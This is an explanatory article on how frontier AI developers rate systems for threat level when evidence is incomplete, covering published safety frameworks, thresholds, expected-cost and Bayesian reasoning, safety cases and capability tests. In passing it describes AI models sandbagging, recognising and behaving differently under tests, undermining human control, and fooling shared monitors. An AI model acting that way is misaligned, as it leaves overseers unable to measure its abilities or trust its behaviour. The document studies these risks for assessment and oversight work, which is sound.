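# How AI systems are rated for threat level when the evidence is incomplete

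## What an AI threat rating says and who issues one

An AI threat rating is a category of danger that a developer, or sometimes an outside body, assigns to an AI system. Developers use ratings to decide how tightly to guard a system's files, who may use it, how closely to watch it and whether to release it. Current ratings cover a few extreme harms: chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, AI research that runs faster than people can oversee, and systems that work against the people running them. A system normally has a separate rating for each kind of harm.

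GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has three threat ratings. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it. OpenAI had announced the Critical rating two days before the release, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same announcement, it judged the model safe enough to sell, saying that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The rating and the judgement don't contradict each other because they are about different things.

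### Capability, behaviour and remaining danger

A capability rating classifies what a system could do with its safeguards removed. Safeguards are measures that limit harm: training the system to refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's files. A residual risk rating is a judgement of the danger that remains with those safeguards in place. Behaviour, which researchers also call propensity, falls between capability and residual risk. It is what a system tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it stays within its task or tampers with the tools that monitor it.

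One of OpenAI's tests on Astra shows how widely a model's capability and its remaining danger can differ. The company gave Astra tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for selected organisations that defend computer systems. The model had the same skill in both cases, so a capability rating has to use the higher figure. An estimate of the danger from ordinary users can rely only partly on the lower one, because a determined attacker will try to get round the refusals. In separate tests with prompts written to do that, Astra refused 91.5%, so the remaining layers of protection had to deal with about one in twelve.

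A model's behaviour can improve while its capability grows. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was much better at hacking. OpenAI treats good behaviour as one of the safeguards, alongside monitoring and restricted permissions, and has no separate category for it.

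In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, its developer, Anthropic (2025), weighed the model's capabilities, its behavioural traits and the safeguards around it to reach a single rating. It concluded that the risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was "very low, but not completely negligible". A very capable system can receive such a rating if it behaves well and people monitor it closely. The rating can also get worse without any change in the system, if the monitoring turns out to have been poor.

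### From a threat model to a rating

Each rating starts from a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could use an AI system to cause harm, and by which steps. For biology, OpenAI considers a novice with basic technical training who tries to make a known pathogen. It assumes this person would mainly lack practical laboratory skills, which are rarely written down, and would need repeated help when experiments go wrong.

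A threshold is the written description of the capability or risk that moves a system into a higher category. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to make a weapon. Counterfactual means beyond what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline. Measuring that directly would require someone to make a weapon, so OpenAI tests a skill thought to be the bottleneck. It checks whether the model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and whether it does so as well as experts.

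An AI threat rating depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a system can do. They may use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, connect it to software tools, or let it work for longer. A careless test makes a strong system look weak. Someone may also find a better method after the test, so OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats AI research as an exception. Outsiders may put far more work into extracting weapons advice than the company's testers do, but hardly anyone will put more work than Google into using its models for AI research. Google DeepMind therefore also judges that capability by how much its own research has sped up.

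Developers rule out a category by showing with enough confidence that a system is below its threshold. When they cannot, they may give a precautionary rating, which places the system in the higher category without proof that it belongs there. Astra's High rating for biology is precautionary, and OpenAI acknowledged that laboratory studies might still overturn it. Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity also began as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability and was tightening its controls. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and believed that Astra met the threshold.

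Some thresholds include uncertainty in their definition. Google DeepMind has one for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model reaches this threshold when its assessors no longer have grounds for confidence that it won't do this, even if nobody has shown that it would.

### Who issues the ratings

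Companies mostly rate their own systems. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later counted twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Outside groups test some models and review some of the reasoning, but the company makes the final decision. Laws in California and the European Union now add further duties, and OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate governance framework for them.

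#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two categories, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but it rated Astra under the existing categories.

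In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that hold back attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

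OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it plans no release. In the 2025 text, the company also committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

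OpenAI's scale has no category below High. The company had "low" and "medium" until 2025 and dropped them because they played no part in its decisions. This makes the scale simpler for the company but less informative for outsiders, because "below High" now covers everything from a model that is useless for the purpose to one that falls just short.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds:

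- Known chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic's shorthand is CB-1). The system can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2). The system can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons in question could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
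- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. People rely heavily on the system and give it broad access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research and development. The system can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security.

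The misalignment threshold is unusual because it depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. An unchanged model could cross the threshold if a company gave it more access.

Anthropic has defined two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress runs at double its former rate, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, the total advance is ninefold, and two such years in one would be an 81-fold advance (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

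Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a single risk report covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. For each threat model, the company discusses whether it has crossed the threshold and then judges the danger that remains after its protections, so crossing a threshold does not by itself determine the verdict. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

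The verdicts are phrases, such as "very low but not negligible", which Anthropic used for the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in a February 2026 report. That month it also judged the risk from automated research to be very low, though METR found the argument for this inadequate in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In August the company raised its verdict on misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's policy defines neither phrase, so the wording shows that its estimate rose but not by how much.

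Anthropic's original scheme used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to grade their precautions against dangerous pathogens. At first, a level could refer to a model or to the protections around it. Since October 2024, Anthropic has used the levels only for protections, which is why its current policy refers to "ASL-3 protections" but not to ASL-3 models.

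#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and that was still the newest version in late July. Its main categories, Critical Capability Levels, are levels of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation (which the company describes as exploratory); and AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harms that are significant but not severe. So far this tier covers weapons and the stealth threshold described above.

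Google DeepMind separates inherent risk, the danger before mitigations, from residual risk, the danger that remains with safeguards in place. It first compares a model's capabilities with the framework's levels. "Alert thresholds" give warning before a model reaches a critical level, so that there is time to respond. If the model has reached a level, staff assess the residual risk. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. An internal governance body, which the framework does not name, then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If a model has reached no level, the company deems it acceptable for further development and release without these steps, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to the harm.

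| Company | What it rates | Who decides | Lowest category, and what it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability in three areas; then whether safeguards suffice | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | "Below High": OpenAI judges that the model has not reached the threshold |
| Anthropic | Whether its models have crossed four thresholds; then the danger left after protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Very low": little danger remains, possibly from a very capable model |
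| Google DeepMind | Capability against critical and tracked levels; then the danger left after mitigations | An internal governance body | No level reached: the model should lack the necessary abilities |

The bottom categories mean different things, and even two capability ratings for the same kind of harm can differ a good deal. For AI research, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires the replacement of its whole research staff or a doubling of the pace of progress. Google DeepMind has one level for a substantial acceleration that has happened and a higher one for a model that could do the work of any of its teams that improve AI. A system could easily be above OpenAI's threshold and below the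 other two companies'. OpenAI therefore claims more when it reports that Astra is below High for self-improvement than Anthropic would by reporting that the same model had not crossed its threshold.

### What "low" or "zero" can mean

None of the three companies issues a rating of zero, and Anthropic stresses that "very low" does not mean negligible. Someone putting these schemes into a chart or spreadsheet might still enter a zero where no threshold was crossed or where a company found little to worry about. That zero can represent at least four different situations.

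Testers may have looked for the capability and found that the system lacks it. Examples are Astra's rating for self-improvement and OpenAI's decision that the model is not Critical in biology, where it did not reach the warning mark on any of four tests. Most readers will assume this meaning. The finding's reliability depends on how well testers drew out the system's abilities and how closely the tests match the threat. OpenAI calls its warning marks for those four tests preliminary, and several of the tasks, such as predicting how mutations change a human protein, are only loosely related to designing a pathogen.

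A low rating can also mean that the system has a dangerous capability but something holds it back. Anthropic's verdicts on remaining danger allow for this, as does OpenAI's finding that Astra's safeguards are sufficient. The restraint may also come from the system's own disposition. Google DeepMind can accept a model at the stealth threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A low rating of this kind holds only as long as the protection works. A security blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives an example. According to the post, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, and concluded that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher during those months than it had believed.

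A model can also receive a low rating because an earlier version had one. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures when it compresses or fine-tunes a model already rated below High, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. Google DeepMind checks new versions of a model for a material change in capability before deciding whether to repeat the full assessment. Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every release, and it adds a separate analysis only for a model that is significantly more capable or, if it is for internal use, significantly riskier. These policies are sensible because nobody could run months of expert trials on every minor update. However, an error in the original assessment carries over to every later version that relies on it. A string of small changes, none large enough to trigger a new assessment, could also add up to a large one.

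A looser form of the same reasoning compares a model with competitors' models. Google DeepMind may view a model more favourably if equally capable systems with weaker protections are already public, because releasing another then adds little danger. A "low" rating on those grounds would cover only the danger the model adds, so the total danger could still be high.

Finally, nobody may have tested at all. Google DeepMind may skip its capability assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers and judges the risk of doing so acceptable. More often, the rating system leaves out a whole subject. OpenAI assigns categories only to harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass persuasion did not meet these criteria and has no rating. Nuclear weapons have no rating either, and OpenAI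 lists them as a subject for further research. The measurability criterion means that a harm nobody knows how to test for will have no rating, however serious it is.

A rating that looks complete can also rest on partial testing. Astra's High rating covers "Biological and Chemical" capability, but all the automated tests that OpenAI lists for the category are biological. The company prioritizes biology because the potential harm is worse, and it uses those results as a proxy for chemistry. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and a likely strength of current systems. When Anthropic reports that the threshold has not been crossed, it has tested this only for AI research and is inferring it for the other fields.

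## How to choose a rating when the evidence is incomplete

Someone who rates an AI system can mistakenly put a dangerous system in the lower category, where it gets weaker safeguards than it needs, or a safe system in the higher one, where the safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate work. When the evidence is incomplete, the right choice depends on how likely the system is to be dangerous and how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

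### The cost of each mistake

Suppose that rating a dangerous system too low costs 100 units and rating a safe system too high costs 5. All the figures in this example are invented. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. The lower category has an expected cost of 100p, because it does harm only if the system is dangerous. The higher category has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). The higher category is therefore the better choice when

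100p > 5(1 − p), that is, when p > 5/105, or about 4.8%.

With these costs, a system that is 95% likely to be safe still belongs in the higher category, which is the reasoning behind a precautionary rating. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If under-rating cost 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. If under-rating cost 100 but over-rating cost 20, it would rise to 16.7%.

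Real losses and probabilities are much harder to find. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes starting with a risk threshold, which is a maximum acceptable level of risk. Analysts then model how particular AI abilities would lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would otherwise become too high. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds that worse outcomes should have lower acceptable probabilities, citing aviation's grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity.

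GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts this kind of estimate for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely today and proposes test results that would indicate AI was lowering them. Anthrax and state weapons programmes would each need a separate analysis, so even a good estimate for this scenario covers only part of what a biological rating has to cover.

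### What a clean test result changes

Suppose an assessor estimates, before any testing, that a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones. It does not flag this system.

Imagine 100 systems like it. Twenty are dangerous, and the test misses 4 of them. Eighty are safe, and the test clears 56. Of the 60 systems without a flag, 4 are dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer:

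(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.04 / 0.60, or about 6.7%.

The clean result has cut the probability that the system is dangerous by two-thirds, but that probability is still above 4.8%, so the system still belongs in the higher category. A flag would have raised the probability to 40% and led to the same category, so this test could not affect the rating. A clean result would justify the lower category only if the test caught at least 86% of dangerous systems.

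Now suppose the testers did a poor job of elicitation, and the test catches only 50% of dangerous systems. It misses 10 of the 20 and still clears 56 safe ones, so a system without a flag has a 15% chance of being dangerous (10 in 66). The test report would show the same result, "no flag", in both cases. To interpret it, the reader needs to know how often the test would have caught a dangerous system, which testers usually have to estimate.

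The starting probability matters just as much. An assessor who began at 10% would end at 3.1% after the same clean result on the better test, and would choose the lower category. The choice switches to the higher category at a starting probability of about 15%. Two people can therefore agree about how bad each wrong rating would be and about every test result, but still choose different ratings because they started with different probabilities.

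An assessor can also postpone the decision and run another test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, two clean results would lower the probability that the system is dangerous to 2%, well below the threshold. With the invented costs, the second test is worth running if it costs less than about 1.9 units. But if both tests miss dangerous systems for the same reason, for example because the testers never gave the model suitable tools, a second clean result adds almost no evidence that the system is safe.

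Companies use a version of this reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) explains that the company may skip expensive studies with human participants if they are unlikely to change its assessment. The principle is sound, but the company has to know roughly what the studies would have found.

### What zero failures can prove

Many low ratings rest on a count of zero: testers ran the system many times and it never did the dangerous thing. If the chance of failure in one trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 0.05:

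(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, that upper limit is about 0.1%.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still produce 1,000 failures in a million uses. Clymer and colleagues call rare, catastrophic failures "black swans" and compare the problem with car safety, where far more cars are on the road than anyone can thoroughly test. Some safety targets are too strict to verify by counting clean trials. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example in which a system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. It would take about 30 million years of clean operation to show that.

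The 3/n bound also requires the trials to be independent and representative of real use. A narrow test can violate both conditions. If testers write 1,000 prompts by making small changes to ten templates, the evidence may be worth closer to ten trials than 1,000, and ten trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 26%. The templates may also leave out the situations in which the system would fail. People who try to misuse a system make this worse because they search for the rare input that works instead of picking inputs at random.

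Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, can break both conditions at once. If a system behaves well whenever it notices a test, its behaviour there no longer represents its behaviour in use. The trials also all succeed for the same reason, so a thousand clean results may contain little more information than one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, reports that the model voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also appeared to distinguish tests from real use in most cases. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour, so the test results are still useful evidence, but applying the formula to the number of clean trials would not give a reliable answer.

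### Arguments for a low rating

Test results support a low rating only as part of an argument. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of argument with three reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who is unable to steal it, might be in jail, or might be honest. The equivalents for an AI system are inability, safeguards (which the paper calls control) and good behaviour. The paper also discusses deference, in which people rely on a trustworthy AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. Developers often argue, too, that a new system is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed.

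#### Inability

An inability argument is an argument that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. First, a red team, a group that plays the part of an attacker, lists the ways someone could use the system to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that the system should be able to do if it could do the dangerous ones. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument about hacking, moving from models of the risk to proxy tasks, test conditions, and results.

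Showing that a system has an ability is easy because it only has to succeed, but a failure has more possible explanations. The testers may have written poor instructions, or the system may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the system, which means briefly training it further, on examples of people completing the proxy tasks. If it still fails, the argument that it lacks the ability is much stronger. But the training can go wrong, and the system might be able to do the task by a method that the examples did not show.

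The argument also has to hold after release, when users may connect the system to new software that makes it more capable and may think of strategies that the red team missed. The usual answer is to require a margin of safety, which means the system should also fail at much easier versions of the task. This worked for early models. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that was so far from dangerous that small errors in testing did not matter.

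That margin shrinks as systems become more capable. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up research. Opus 5 beat the highest human-based thresholds on all but two, so the company no longer treats the set as evidence that a model lacks this ability. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, along with measures of how fast the company's research is moving. Opus 5 may well be unable to replace Anthropic's researchers, but that conclusion now depends more on judgement.

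#### Safeguards

A developer that can't show that its AI system is unable to cause harm can argue instead that safeguards will prevent the harm. The red team then looks for ways around the safeguards, on the pessimistic assumption that some users, and possibly the system itself, will use the best strategy available to them. The developer must also keep the model's files secure, because a thief could run the model without any filters.

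Anthropic takes this approach to known chemical and biological weapons. It finds it hard to tell whether Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have reached its CB-1 threshold, so it protects them as if they had. The protections include real-time filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft. If the protections work, Anthropic doesn't need to know exactly how capable the models are.

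The red team has some advantages over real attackers. It knows how the safeguards work and can try again as often as it likes. Clymer and colleagues expect these advantages to be enough for moderately capable systems but perhaps not for systems that can devise plans no human tester would think of.

It is also hard to say how much danger remains with the safeguards in place. In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls the remaining risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible" in the summary and "very low but not negligible" in the detailed conclusions. When Anthropic changed its misalignment rating in August, it treated "low" and "very low" as different ratings.

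#### Good behaviour

Developers can also argue that a system would not cause harm even if it had the chance. They test its behaviour in many situations, find that it follows the rules, and infer that it will continue to. The limits of counting failures matter most for this argument. Real use also differs systematically from testing. It lasts longer, more people try to trick the system, and the system may have chances to cause harm that it never had in testing.

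Engineers deal with rare failures by adding backups. A car with separate brakes on each wheel can stop even if one cable snaps. Similarly, a developer can use several AI systems to monitor another, so that they would all have to fail together before anyone was harmed. This helps only if their failures are independent. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a single well-crafted input might fool them all. According to Clymer and colleagues, making this argument confidently for advanced systems will probably require fundamental advances in research.

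### Rating by comparison

Comparing a new system with an older one can save a great deal of testing. If the older system is safe and the new one is no more capable, the new one should be safe too. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that such arguments often failed to establish how well the older system had been assessed. Many also set no numerical limit on how much worse the new system could be.

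Anthropic used two comparisons for Sonnet 5. For automated AI research, it compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. Sonnet 5 scored lower on every automated test. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the tests measure the right abilities, Sonnet 5 is almost certainly below it too.

For novel biological weapons (CB-2), Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 "comparable" to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and repeated that model's conclusion. This reasoning is weaker because "comparable" covers mixed results. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on virology questions but mostly did better at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Sonnet 5, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. The new rating therefore keeps the old one's uncertainty about how much the model might speed up the work of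 people who already have the expertise to develop such weapons.

Opus 5 was harder to rate. It matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. On the virology questions, for example, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Opus 5 was about as good as the best people in the US job market. It fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on most measures when both models could study earlier attempts and improve on them.

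Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model and that Opus 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. The company's most concrete evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design, on its own, 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in a single run. In two runs, an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 designs once, after dropping part of the goal, and nothing the other time.

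Three runs are too few to rank the models by success rate. If the two Opus 5 runs count as independent trials, two failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 78%. How Opus 5 failed is more informative. It got stuck checking its own work, and Anthropic had seen it do the same on other tasks. That is a weakness in a long project, but if clearer instructions could prevent it, the failures reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability.

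Anthropic's reason for skipping human trials is also nearly circular. The company limited its testing because Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5, but the automated tests had not settled whether it did.

A similar problem arises when a company finds no clear difference between two models. Anthropic combines many test results into an index of general capability, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. The margins of error overlap almost entirely, so the models are hard to tell apart, and Opus 5 could still be somewhat stronger. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no more dangerous should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller.

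Even a perfect comparison with an older model is only as reliable as the older model's rating. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version of Mythos, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the CB-2 threshold. But it found that the rating relied too heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and that poor elicitation might have affected one of the automated tests.

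### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case brings these arguments together in a document that others can check. Buhl and colleagues describe four parts. The scope is the system covered and how people will use it. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments are the reasons the system meets that standard, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer normally writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and the people responsible use it to decide whether to go ahead.

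Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, defence and other industries later adopted them. A safety case is more demanding than a checklist because the developer has to justify the standard as well as show that the system meets it. In AI, justifying the standard means explaining why a system just below a capability threshold would be safe enough to release.

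The developer also bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. With the invented costs, for example, the decision rule would require the developer to show that the system is at least 95.2% likely to be safe. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, requires no safety case for the finding that a model is below every critical level.

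A safety case can also create false confidence, because the people who write it want the project to go ahead and a reviewer may not notice what they have left out. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod MR2, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest using both, with an outside team arguing against the developer as if the system were on trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. This is a reason for caution about the format, but someone still needs to look for the gaps in a safety case.

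Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of safety cases for AI, which they think rest mostly on the developer having tested the system before release and found no serious problems. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but people trust the planes mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. A safety case written at the end may become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They recommend starting much earlier, for example by removing information about weapons from the training data, and continuing until the system goes out of use.

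AI developers could follow much of this advice now, which would give them evidence that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour in tests. But this evidence can't fully replace testing because, as Lee and colleagues point out, engineers don't specify an AI system's abilities in advance and discover many of them after training. Monitoring after release can provide some of the missing evidence, but no more than a tenth of the studies in their review connected safety claims to it.

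### How a single final threshold favours "not crossed"

The wording of a threshold can also shift the burden of proof. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which describes the complete process from designing a novel biological weapon to releasing it. No company can ethically test whether a model can help with all of that, so companies test parts of the process instead. A company then needs strong evidence about every part to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it hasn't. Companies will therefore tend to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed, even if everyone involved is honest.

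Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that making a weapon takes five steps, and each step has a test that detects the relevant ability 90% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, a model that can do all five steps will pass all five tests only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the company requires five passes for a "crossed" verdict, it will wrongly clear 41% of fully capable models. A model with a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing would still have about a 9% chance after a "not crossed" verdict, even if the tests never wrongly flagged a safe model. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, that is too high for the lower category.

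The post proposes adding intermediate warning levels based on things a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a laboratory task with the model's help and how often a human has to correct the model's work. The company would commit in advance to which results trigger stronger protections. Partial evidence would then count in favour of acting, and the company would have to justify a decision not to act. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already serve a similar purpose.

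The post's main example is Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but still added protections against that threat. No rule required them in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", so they depended on the company's discretion.

A company can avoid this bias by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence rules it out, as Anthropic does for CB-1. Its approach to CB-2 could still be reasonable if it thinks a model is much less likely to have crossed that threshold, or that the extra safeguards would cost much more. But outsiders can judge this only if Anthropic gives its reasons and, ideally, a rough probability.

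Warning levels would also have problems. The post does not claim the expertise to define them, and a badly chosen measure could trigger warnings about harmless models. Each new level would have borderline cases. Even so, mistakes at an intermediate level should usually do less harm, because the response would be smaller.

### The cost of rating too high

A company that always chose the higher category would cause harm too, because the abilities that help an attacker find a flaw in a program also help the program's owner fix it. Anthropic blocked both uses in its Fable 5 model, then relaxed the rule for Opus 5 so that customers could look for flaws in source code. It still blocked searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often need, but let security professionals apply for exemptions. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also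 refused more legitimate ones.

Frequent warnings can also lead staff to stop taking them seriously. In the earlier example, the rule puts all 60 systems without a flag in the higher category, although 56 of them are safe. Staff who repeatedly see "dangerous" systems turn out to be harmless may respond too slowly to one of the other four. This effect is easy to leave out of the calculation because it appears only in later decisions.

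Including it could change the rating. After the clean test result, the system had a 6.7% chance of being dangerous, and over-rating it caused a loss of 5 units. If the true loss were just over 7, the lower category would be the better choice. The objection is therefore a good reason to estimate the loss from over-rating carefully, but it doesn't show that the two mistakes are equally bad.

Developers can also limit the drawbacks of a higher rating, because it doesn't have to bar everyone from using the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes its threshold for biological risk as a point where a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. A company can begin with more testing, restrict only the most dangerous uses and make exceptions for people with a good reason, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity. It can also reverse a restriction that proves unnecessary,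 which it couldn't do with a catastrophe.

British safety regulation requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop only when further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule favours safety but still sets a limit. Feakins and colleagues note that the limit matters for AI because some people fear human extinction. If an assessor treated that outcome as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it would justify any precaution, and every system would belong in the highest category.

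Restrictions are also easier to defend, and to lift, if the company has worked out its reasons beforehand. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, which designs biological tests for AI models, draws this lesson from an episode in which the public lost access to Fable and later regained it. SecureBio argues that the people making such decisions had little to help them decide deliberately and explain their decisions. It expects improvisation to be far more dangerous in biology, where abilities are harder to measure than in cybersecurity and the harm from a mistake could spread from person to person.

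## Capability tests and the scores that separate categories

A company can work out its reasons in advance by deciding which test scores will count as a warning. In biology, one of OpenAI's marks is 36.4% on a set of laboratory questions. OpenAI calls a score like this an indicative threshold, meaning a sign that a model may have reached the written threshold.

### How a written threshold becomes a number

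The 36.4% figure comes from TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests OpenAI uses for its High category in biology. OpenAI began with the main obstacle for novices, practical laboratory work, and in particular working out why an experiment has failed.

The next test measured a harmless stand-in for that skill. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps. They wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question includes a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to find and fix the mistake.

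OpenAI then gave the 156 questions to 12 other experts and took the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. About one expert in five scored higher.

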